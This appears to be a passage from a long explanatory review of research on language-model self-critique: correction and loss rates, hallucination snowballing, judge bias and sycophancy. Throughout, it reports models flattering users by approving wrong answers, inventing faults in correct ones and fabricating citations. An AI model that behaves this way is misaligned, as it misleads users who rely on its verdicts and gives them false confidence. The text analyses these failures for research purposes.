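|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 6.4% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 78.2% | 6.8% |
| SAT | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 60.3% | 16.7% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| HLE | Mistral Large | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 81.5% |
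| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 78.0% |
| HLE | DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 71.5% |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15.5% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% |
| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 9.3% | 24.8% | 55.3% |

On SAT, revision corrected about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all items from right to wrong. Even Mistral Large, the weakest model there, corrected half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Intrinsic self-correction worked well here, and the objections about answer keys don't apply.

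It is unclear how much of the gain came from reviewing an answer. Both prompts explained when a clause counts as satisfied, but only the second told the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues checked that the second prompt contained no new information about the task, but adding its procedure to the first prompt might have prevented some of the errors. Bohnet and colleagues found that whether a critique works at all can depend on such instructions.

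Results on a third test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, suggest that ease of checking matters beyond logic formulas. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 23 of its sub-tasks for how easy an answer is to verify. Revision tended to help more on sub-tasks rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). It raised accuracy by an average of 12.7 points on arithmetic with times and dates, but lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there is little to check an answer against.

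On HLE, most wrong answers stayed wrong after revision, and the models changed a large share of their few right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose for all five models because each corrected more wrong answers than it made right answers wrong. The rates below are calculated from the outcomes above.

| Model on HLE | First accuracy | Correction rate (c) | Loss rate (k) | Break-even accuracy | Final accuracy |
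|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 10% | 63% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 21.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 26.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 37.0% | 35.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite initially answered 33 of 200 questions correctly. Revision made 17 of those answers wrong and corrected 31 of the 167 wrong ones, for a total of 47 right answers. Since about half of the right answers were lost, the critic was clearly not identifying them reliably. Accuracy still rose by 7 percentage points because the first answers included about five times as many wrong ones as right ones.

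### Could guessing have done as well?

On multiple-choice questions, a model can correct some wrong answers by chance. Suppose each question has *n* options and the model switches a share *r* of its answers to another option at random. Every right answer it switches becomes wrong, so k = *r*. Each wrong answer it switches has a 1/(*n* − 1) chance of becoming right, so c = *r*/(*n* − 1). The break-even accuracy is then 1/*n* for any *r*, so random switching raises accuracy whenever the model starts below chance.

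Four of the five models may have started below chance. Their first answers scored between 9.5% and 16.5%, and chance would be 20% with five options. Scores below chance are plausible on HLE because it excludes questions that the leading models of the time could answer, and many of the remaining questions have a tempting wrong option.

If Flash Lite had switched 52% of its answers at random, still assuming five options per question, it would have lost the same 17 right answers and fixed about 21 or 22 wrong ones, raising its accuracy to about 19%. Guessing every answer would have given 20%. Revision reached 23.5%, so guessing could explain part of the gain but probably not all of it. With ten options instead of five, random switching would have lowered accuracy.

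Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most informative case because it started well above chance, so guessing would have lowered its accuracy. Its percentages correspond to 161 answered questions. Revision corrected 17 wrong answers and made 15 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of two.

A second attempt can also help because the model reasons afresh, even if the critique contributes nothing. Researchers could test this by asking the same question again without showing the model its first answer or the critique, then comparing the results. Stav and colleagues left repeated sampling and voting for future work. Until someone runs that comparison, the gains on HLE are weak evidence that models can find their own errors on questions that are too hard for them. The very low loss rates on SAT, however, cannot come from guessing.

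### High correction rates with little gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of methods, reports more favourable results. It covers intrinsic and tool-assisted methods on seven sets of roughly 100 questions each, with results averaged over many models. *Self-Refine* improved accuracy by 1 to 22 points on all six sets where it was tested. *Reflexion* without its outside tools lowered accuracy on five of the same six, by as much as 19 points on GSM8K.

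On GSM8K, the gains from critique and revision mostly disappear when compared with a better first answer. *Self-Refine* raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but asking the models to reason step by step in a single pass gave 92.0%. Better first answers do not explain the gain on MATH, a set of harder problems, where step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and *Self-Refine* raised it by 6.7.

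The 22-point gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would have scored 25% if the prompts included the options. Qwen2.5 72B started at 9.9%. Scores this low suggest that something other than missing knowledge, such as the answer format or the prompt, lowered the first scores, and a second pass might fix that without any scientific insight. Tie and colleagues do not report error bars for these results.

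They also measured correction and loss rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a method called Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions that would test its draft, answers them and revises. The rates look good, and the table combines them with the accuracy of Claude's first answers on each set, assuming that the same rates would apply to that set.

| Test | First accuracy | Correction rate (c) | Loss rate (k) | Break-even accuracy | Expected change |
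|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | +0.2 points |

On HotpotQA, Claude corrected more than half of its wrong answers and changed only one in fifteen of its right answers to wrong ones, yet the loop would barely change its accuracy. Claude starts with so many more right answers than wrong ones that even a small loss rate cancels the repairs. This is one reason strong models tend to gain little from an extra round of critique. Another may be that the model has already corrected itself while producing the first answer, as Tie and colleagues suggest for DeepSeek-V3.

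### When sorting by first score creates the pattern

Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI, reported that critique has opposite effects on easy and hard tasks. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini through five rounds of critique and revision on 50 visual reasoning tasks. Overall accuracy fell by about 10%. The company then classed tasks as easy for a model if its initial score was at least 75% and hard if it was below 35%.

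| Model | Group | First score | After five rounds | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy | 98.1% | 56.9% | 0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | Easy | 94.2% | 78.4% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3 | 0 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 0.0% | 20.0% | 1 | 0 |

The gains that Snorkel AI reports on hard tasks come from four tasks, and sorting tasks by difficulty would produce a similar pattern even without a critic. Snorkel AI may still be right that a critic invents faults in good answers and finds real ones in bad answers.

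Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 equally difficult tasks. On the first attempt, it solves 30 and fails 20, and someone labels the 30 "easy" and the 20 "hard". When the model retries every task with no feedback, its accuracy falls from 100% to about 60% on the "easy" tasks and rises from 0% to about 60% on the "hard" ones, although the tasks are equally difficult and the model has not changed.

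Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group selected for very high or very low scores contains some results due partly to luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next attempt. The limits of the scale add to the effect, because scores cannot fall below zero or rise above the maximum. It is therefore unsurprising that every change in the hard group was upwards and every change in the easy group downwards.

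Regression to the mean is weaker in practice than in this example because real tasks differ in difficulty. It also cannot explain the overall fall, since the imaginary model solves about 30 tasks both times. The critiques therefore probably caused some of the damage. Snorkel AI describes a case in which the model changed a correct "yes" to "no" after wrongly detecting a two-pixel discrepancy. To separate the two effects, one could sort the tasks using one set of attempts and measure the change using another, or let the models answer five more times without critique.

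Snorkel AI advises developers to skip critique on easy tasks and to use three to five rounds on hard ones. The break-even rule by itself supports skipping critique on easy tasks, because when a model is nearly always right, revision could spoil many correct answers and fix few wrong ones. Whether more rounds help on a hard task depends on why it is hard. A model may find a calculation error on another pass, but on the HLE questions, between 55% and 82% of all answers were wrong both before and after revision.

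## How hallucination severity limits self-critique

The severity of an error partly determines whether a wrong answer survives every round of critique or gets corrected in the first. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Its severity has three parts: how far the statement is from the truth, how much of the rest of the answer depends on it, and how confidently the model states it.

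If a model says Dorothy Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize in 1962 instead of 1964, the rest of its answer can stay as it is. If it adds that she shared the prize with Max Perutz and John Kendrew, who did win in 1962, the second error depends on the first. The answer is now worse but also more consistent, because the names fit the year, so a reviewer looking for contradictions has fewer to find.

### Crude fabrications and plausible ones

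Errors that are far from the truth are easier to catch. In the trivia test by Kumaran and colleagues, for example, Gemma accepted most of its own errors but almost no answers unrelated to the question.

Models also handle crude cases better when they answer questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models were more likely to admit ignorance about the invented works and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contains nothing about an invented work but just enough about an obscure one to encourage a guess.

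The main part of *HalluHard* consists of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Each has an opening question and two follow-ups, and the models were told to cite sources. A separate system with web search then checked the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate with web search, at 30%, but its rate without web search was 60%.

On research questions, citing a source that does not exist or has the wrong details was less common than crediting a source with something it does not support:

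| Model | Faulty reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A model may recognise a paper's title without having learned what the paper found. It can then confirm that the reference is genuine but cannot check the claim attributed to the paper.

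*HalluHard* shows that models repeat their mistakes, though it does not test self-critique, since an outside system does the checking. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in first replies reappeared later in the conversation. Reasoning for longer before answering had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% without reasoning and between 26% and 34% with it, while Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

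People also miss plausible fabrications. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reading a model's answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed invented citation details. One expert noticed a mistake only because it was in the expert's own name. The experts found more errors when they had a list of error types to look for.

### Why a model guesses when it does not know

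In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper traces such guesses to both pretraining and post-training.

In pre-training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements in this task are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that

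error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

Here V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday this ratio is tiny, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that pre-training tends to keep small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from random dates will therefore produce many false birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors.

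This theorem shows that poor judging leads to poor answering, but the claim that a model cannot critique what it cannot solve depends on the converse, that poor answering implies poor judging. Suppose that for every person, a model gives half its probability to the right birthday and half to one particular wrong date. It answers wrongly half the time. As a classifier, though, it accepts every right date and only one of the 364 wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is about 0.1%. It still accepts the one wrong date it would have to reject when reviewing its own answer.

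Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate on facts that follow no pattern to how often those facts appear in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. The reasoning comes from a statistical method associated with Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

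Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score zero. A guess with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average.

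OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A review prompt that allows only "right" or "wrong" as a verdict removes that option, so a model that guessed the answer has to guess again about whether it is correct.

### How one false statement leads to others

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is influenced by those before it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed that a model may invent facts to support an earlier mistake. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, American senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning, and were usually wrong. The models then justified their answers. For instance, GPT-4 stated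 that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models about their false supporting claims in a new conversation, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models therefore often had the knowledge to avoid these errors. However, every claim in this test was false, so a model that habitually answered "no" would have done well. The test did not measure how many true claims the models would have accepted.

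Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the wrong answers, so this form of snowballing is less of a problem for current reasoning models. A mistake partway through the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes.

*Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) looks for the same effect in longer texts by measuring how much of an answer depends on a false claim. GPT-4o checks an image description sentence by sentence, records the first hallucination, and sorts the later ones into those that follow from it and those that do not.

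In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often false claims follow one another in long factual answers, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false if the previous claim was false, and this ratio rose with model size. The pattern remained in answers that mixed true and false claims, so hard topics alone are unlikely to explain it. But neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, and if that detail is obscure, both could be false without one causing the other.

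Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable depends on using ratios, which compare how often a claim is false after a false claim with how often it is false after a true one. After a true claim, the next was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim, so the larger model was more reliable in both situations. Similarly, on one set of questions, the largest Qwen3 model's hallucination rate more than doubled over the course of an answer, from 11% to about 28%, but was still below the 63% at which the smallest model started.

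The findings on uncertainty matter more for self-critique. One common warning sign of a false claim is high semantic entropy, which means that repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the run. Once a model has stated a false premise, it seems to be less uncertain about the claims that follow from it. The warning is therefore weaker for these later claims, but the comparison includes only false claims, so it doesn't show whether semantic entropy still separates them from true ones.

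Chakrabarti also argues that part of the error is invisible to the model in principle. For each possible next token, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability for it minus the logarithm of a stronger model's probability. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the theorem about birthdays.) The average squared disagreement then splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

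Only the first part depends on the model's own uncertainty. The variance depends on the stronger model's probabilities, so the weaker model cannot calculate it, but it may still carry signals that correlate with it. For example, Gekhman and colleagues found that models' internal states contained information about correct answers that their output did not reveal.

Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities at risky points to reduce the variance while keeping the average fixed, and the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. This suggests that the later errors were avoidable, though the method depends on consulting a stronger model at every step.

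### Critiques that invent errors

Models also hallucinate when they write critiques. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for scientific papers, gives them only the text of each paper, but in rare cases they still made specific criticisms of figures they had never seen. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes false criticisms that models support with invented or unrelated references. Human reviewers make similar mistakes. *HalluPeer* (2026) ran a hallucination detector on 13,803 human-written reviews from a 2024 conference, and a manual check of 200 flagged cases found real errors of the same types.

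These examples concern other people's work, whereas *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* measures how often a model finds fault with its own correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. Gemini and two models from other companies then reviewed its solutions, and Gemini revised any that a reviewer rejected. The table gives the results, with accuracy among accepted answers calculated from the counts.

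| Reviewer | Right answers accepted (T) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy among accepted answers | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-critique) | 65% | 15% | 83% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 44% | 71% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% | 53% | 52% |

Gemini rejected 18 of its 52 right answers, or 35%, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. Not every rejection involves an invented error, because a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. The reviewers also received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so Gemini may have rejected some solutions because earlier steps were missing.

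Self-critique did little lasting damage here only because Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers it had rejected. It changed the other three, and all became wrong. Its verdicts were still informative, and self-critique would have worked better than the outside reviewer if the goal were only to discard doubtful answers. But Gemini fixed only 9 of the 41 wrong answers it rejected, so the 6-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

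How a prompt asks for criticism can also produce false objections. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of over 700 programs, along with a description of what each program should do. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so it was probably the request for an explanation and a fix, rather than anything the models wrote in response, that led them to expect a fault.

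### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

If stronger models make fewer but more severe errors, self-critique should correct a smaller share of them. Li reports such a pattern and calls it the accuracy-correction paradox. In Li's experiment, three models each attempted 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then reviewed their incorrect solutions.

| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Corrected in one review | Corrected within three rounds |
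|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |

The difference after one review is too small to rely on. If DeepSeek had corrected three more errors, its rate would have matched GPT-3.5's, and the margins of error overlap widely. The difference after three rounds is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

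Li's explanation is that stronger models' errors tend to come from misreading a problem or reasoning badly about it, while weaker models' errors are more often in arithmetic, which is easier to fix. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not detect the misunderstanding. The explanation also fits the results only loosely, since calculation errors were a smaller share of Claude's errors than of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude corrected slightly more of its errors in one review.

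A simpler explanation is that a strong model solves the easy problems, so most of its errors are on the hardest problems or on ones with a wrong answer key. Suppose no model can solve 12 of the 500 problems, and all three models correct 30% of their other errors in one review. DeepSeek would then correct about 5 errors, Claude 41 and GPT-3.5 47, which is very close to what Li found. In this example, the models are equally good at correcting themselves and differ only in which problems they got wrong.

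Comparing the models on problems that all three got wrong would help separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this by comparing solvers on shared problems. They still found strong solvers' errors harder to detect, which gives the idea of deeper errors some independent support.

Li's figures also show that a model can correct an error without detecting it. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, presumably by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored 100%. Without right answers in the test, the experiment also does not show how many of them the extra rounds would have made wrong.

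Giving a model its own judgment of where its error was reduced the number of corrections from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude. Li writes that such hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. The hints probably did harm partly because some were wrong and directed the revision to the wrong step.

### Telling a harmful revision from a helpful one

A natural safeguard against critiques that ruin answers is to let the model revise and then block only the harmful changes. Hu showed why this is difficult in *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026). Hu calls a revision harmful if it abandons a right answer and beneficial if it abandons a wrong one. Once an answer has changed, the label depends only on whether the first answer was right, so sorting harmful revisions from beneficial ones is the same task as judging the first answer.

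In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the opposite answer after being shown that three other models had chosen it. To block the change, a filter would have had to identify the first answer as correct.

The equivalence is true by definition and applies to any revision, including one that follows self-critique. The difficulty is greater than the equivalence suggests, because "beneficial" includes replacing one wrong answer with another. Even if a filter identified the first answer as wrong, that would not establish whether the new one was right.

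How well a filter works depends on the model's self-knowledge, or how well signals such as its confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measures this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares self-knowledge with how well the best available signal separated harmful from beneficial revisions, on science questions (ARC) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

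| Model | ARC: self-knowledge | ARC: harmful vs beneficial | TruthfulQA: self-knowledge | TruthfulQA: harmful vs beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Only Gemma on ARC did better at sorting revisions than at judging its answers. That result comes from 35 revisions. It does not contradict the proof, because the proof equates the two tasks only for changed answers, while the self-knowledge columns cover all answers. All four models scored lower on self-knowledge on TruthfulQA than on ARC, as one would expect if they had learned some of the misconceptions it tests. The limit also applied to larger models, with Qwen2.5 72B scoring 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

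Hu tried several ways to build a better filter. A confidence gate, which keeps the first answer when the model seemed sure of it, blocked about 95% of harmful revisions but also most of the beneficial ones. A more elaborate version did no better than a plain confidence threshold. A classifier based on the model's internal states scored 0.81–0.83, within the range of the self-knowledge scores. Another, based on the reasons the models gave for changing their answers, scored 0.46, which is about chance. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also found that six frontier models' explanations of an error did not reliably match their accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

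The most direct attempt was activation steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs. Hu pushed these states along the direction that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, to try to make the model keep right answers and give up wrong ones. At moderate strengths, this changed how often the models revised but affected harmful and beneficial revisions almost equally. At the highest strength, it prevented 65% of Qwen2.5 3B's harmful revisions and 31% of its beneficial ones. This separates the two somewhat, though no better than the model's self-knowledge would allow. Hu does not consider it a usable filter because it blocks too many beneficial revisions.

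A filter that blocks revisions can raise accuracy even when a model's self-knowledge is imperfect, depending on how many revisions are harmful and how many are corrections. In one set of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5 7B, 333 were harmful, so blocking all 452 would have kept 333 right answers and lost at most 119 corrections. The models in these experiments revised because other models disagreed with them, and the proportion of harmful revisions may be different when a model criticises itself.

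The scores also depend on the kind of question. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 confidence measures on five models, using a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is perfect. The measures scored between 0.45 and 0.64 when each question had one right answer and missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. All of them scored lower when a question had several acceptable answers, and the score for the models' stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. A model may be unsure because it lacks an answer or because it has several good ones, and a single confidence score does not distinguish the two.

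## How sycophancy turns ignorance into approval

A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones usually still has to give a verdict, so its verdict depends on something other than whether the answer is correct. One possibility is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the other party at the expense of accuracy. However, models also approve wrong answers for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone.

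Suppose a model reviews the claim that Dorothy Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize in 1962 and calls it correct. It may not have learned when she won. It may have learned that the year was 1964 but defer to a user who sounds sure of 1962. It may have just written the claim itself and check its own text less strictly than other people's. Or it may tend to approve claims regardless of their content or source.

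Experiments can help tell these causes apart. If the model reliably answers 1964 when asked neutrally in a new conversation, it probably did not approve 1962 out of ignorance. If its verdict changes when the same sentence is presented as the user's claim instead of its own, the apparent author affects its judgment. Including right answers in the test can reveal a habit of saying yes, because that habit raises both acceptance rates, T and F.

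*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, to describe how model judges may favour their own answers. A model could favour an answer because the conversation marks it as the model's own, or because it resembles what the model would have written. Resemblance can have this effect even when the model isn't told who wrote the answer, as in the experiments where models accepted answers similar to their own.

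*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models acting as judges approved feedback on Python programs in AICET's experiment. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. No user had expressed an opinion, so deference to a user cannot explain these approvals. The judges still looked accurate overall because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

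### How bias decides the verdict

A critic that knows nothing about a subject can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so its bias determines how many it approves. Suppose two such critics review a solver's 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right. One is inclined to agree and approves 95% of the answers, while the other has been told to find faults and approves 40%.

| | Inclined to agree (T = F = 95%) | Told to find faults (T = F = 40%) |
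|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 285 | 120 |
| Wrong answers approved | 665 | 280 |
| Right answers rejected | 15 | 180 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 35 | 420 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 30% | 30% |

The stricter critic approves 385 fewer wrong answers than the agreeable one, but it also rejects 165 more right ones. An answer it approves is no more likely to be right than one the agreeable critic approves. If the model then revises every rejected answer, it could make 180 right answers wrong with the strict critic, compared with 15 with the agreeable one.

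Both critics are invented, but real ones can be nearly unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the graph colourings that Stechly and colleagues showed it, right or wrong, so ignorance does not always lead to approval.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) describes leniency with a simple model that separates knowledge from bias. A judge applies the marking criteria correctly with probability *p*. Otherwise it ignores them and calls the answer correct with probability *q*. This gives

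T = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* and F = (1 − *p*)*q*.

Subtracting F from T gives *p*, so the gap between the two rates depends only on how often the judge really checks. Changing *q* raises or lowers both rates. When *p* is zero, both rates equal *q*, and the verdict reflects only the judge's bias.

Once the critic knows something, its bias affects what share of the answers it approves are right. If *p* rises to 0.3 in the example, the agreeable critic has a T of 96.5% and an F of 66.5%, and about 38% of the answers it approves are right. The fault-finding critic has a T of 58% and an F of 28%, and the share is about 47%. So telling a critic to be strict can make its approval more trustworthy, but only if it has some knowledge.

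Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, makes the same separation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models deciding when to act. With T as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate, its two measures are

sensitivity *d′* = z(T) − z(F) and criterion *c* = −½(z(T) + z(F)).

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left, and the criterion *c* is unrelated to the correction rate. A negative criterion means the critic tends to say yes. Both critics in the table have a sensitivity of zero, but the agreeable critic's criterion is about −1.6 and the fault-finder's is about +0.3.

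In the results from Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more invalid feedback than any other judge. Its T of 83.8% and F of 46.5% give a sensitivity of about 1.1. A judge with a T of 96% and an F of 75%, the limits that most of the judges exceeded, would have about the same sensitivity. By this measure, Gemini was less inclined than such a judge to call feedback valid, but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. The calculation assumes that the evidence behind the verdicts follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of language models.

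It can be hard to change a model's bias (its criterion) without also changing its ability to discriminate (its sensitivity). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether changing a model's temperature shifts only the criterion, and found that it also changes the sensitivity.

Uninformative approval can also mislead the person who receives it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a rational person who has a hypothesis and asks a chatbot for more evidence. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis and the person treats them as independent evidence, the person becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that every number is even. Of those who saw random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% discovered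 it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot. The agreeable critic in the table creates a similar problem, because a reader may take its approval as evidence even though an approved answer still has a 30% chance of being right.

### What sycophancy means when a model does not know

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only when the model demonstrably knows the right answer. For example, a model that can subtract 12 from 18 is sycophantic if it agrees with a user who believes the result is 5. To test this knowledge, they first ask the question neutrally. The model must give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts, and that answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable one.

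This filter keeps ignorance from being counted as sycophancy, and it can change the results considerably. Qwen3-30B hardly ever agreed with a false claim about the simple sums and facts that passed the filter. On a harder test about common misconceptions, where Vennemeyer and colleagues did not apply the filter, 49.8% of its answers agreed with the user's misinformation. The questions also differed, so ignorance may not explain the whole gap. But the 49.8% does not measure deference alone, because the model may have shared some of the users' misconceptions.

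The filter also excludes the cases that matter most for self-critique. A model that doesn't know when Hodgkin won isn't abandoning a belief when it agrees with a user who says 1962. Agreeing may be reasonable, since people who name a year are presumably right more often than a random guess.

The word "sycophancy" can still have a clear meaning when a model doesn't know the answer, if it refers to why the model approves. In sycophantic confirmation, a model approves a flawed answer because the situation invites agreement, not because its check supports the answer. A researcher can test for this without establishing what the model knows, by keeping the answer fixed and changing the situation. If an ignorant model approves the answer 1962 when a confident user proposes it but not when it is unattributed, the user's presence made the difference. If the model approves 95% of claims in both situations,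 it has a general tendency to approve.

A model that changes its verdict may be trying to please the user, or it may have treated the user's confidence as evidence. Its wording can help distinguish the two. The reply "I can't check this, but you may be right" honestly gives the user's claim some weight while admitting that the model hasn't verified it, whereas "Yes, 1962 is correct" falsely implies that the model checked the date.

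### How preference training can reward agreement

To train a chatbot, developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that this model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) connected this training with sycophancy. According to a summary in *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), both human feedback and the models that predict it favour persuasive but untruthful answers.

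People who rate answers have the same difficulty as a critic who doesn't know the answer. A rater who does not know when Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize cannot tell that 1964 is right and 1962 is wrong, and has to judge by how convincing or agreeable each answer seems. Preference training may therefore encourage agreement most on the questions raters know least about.

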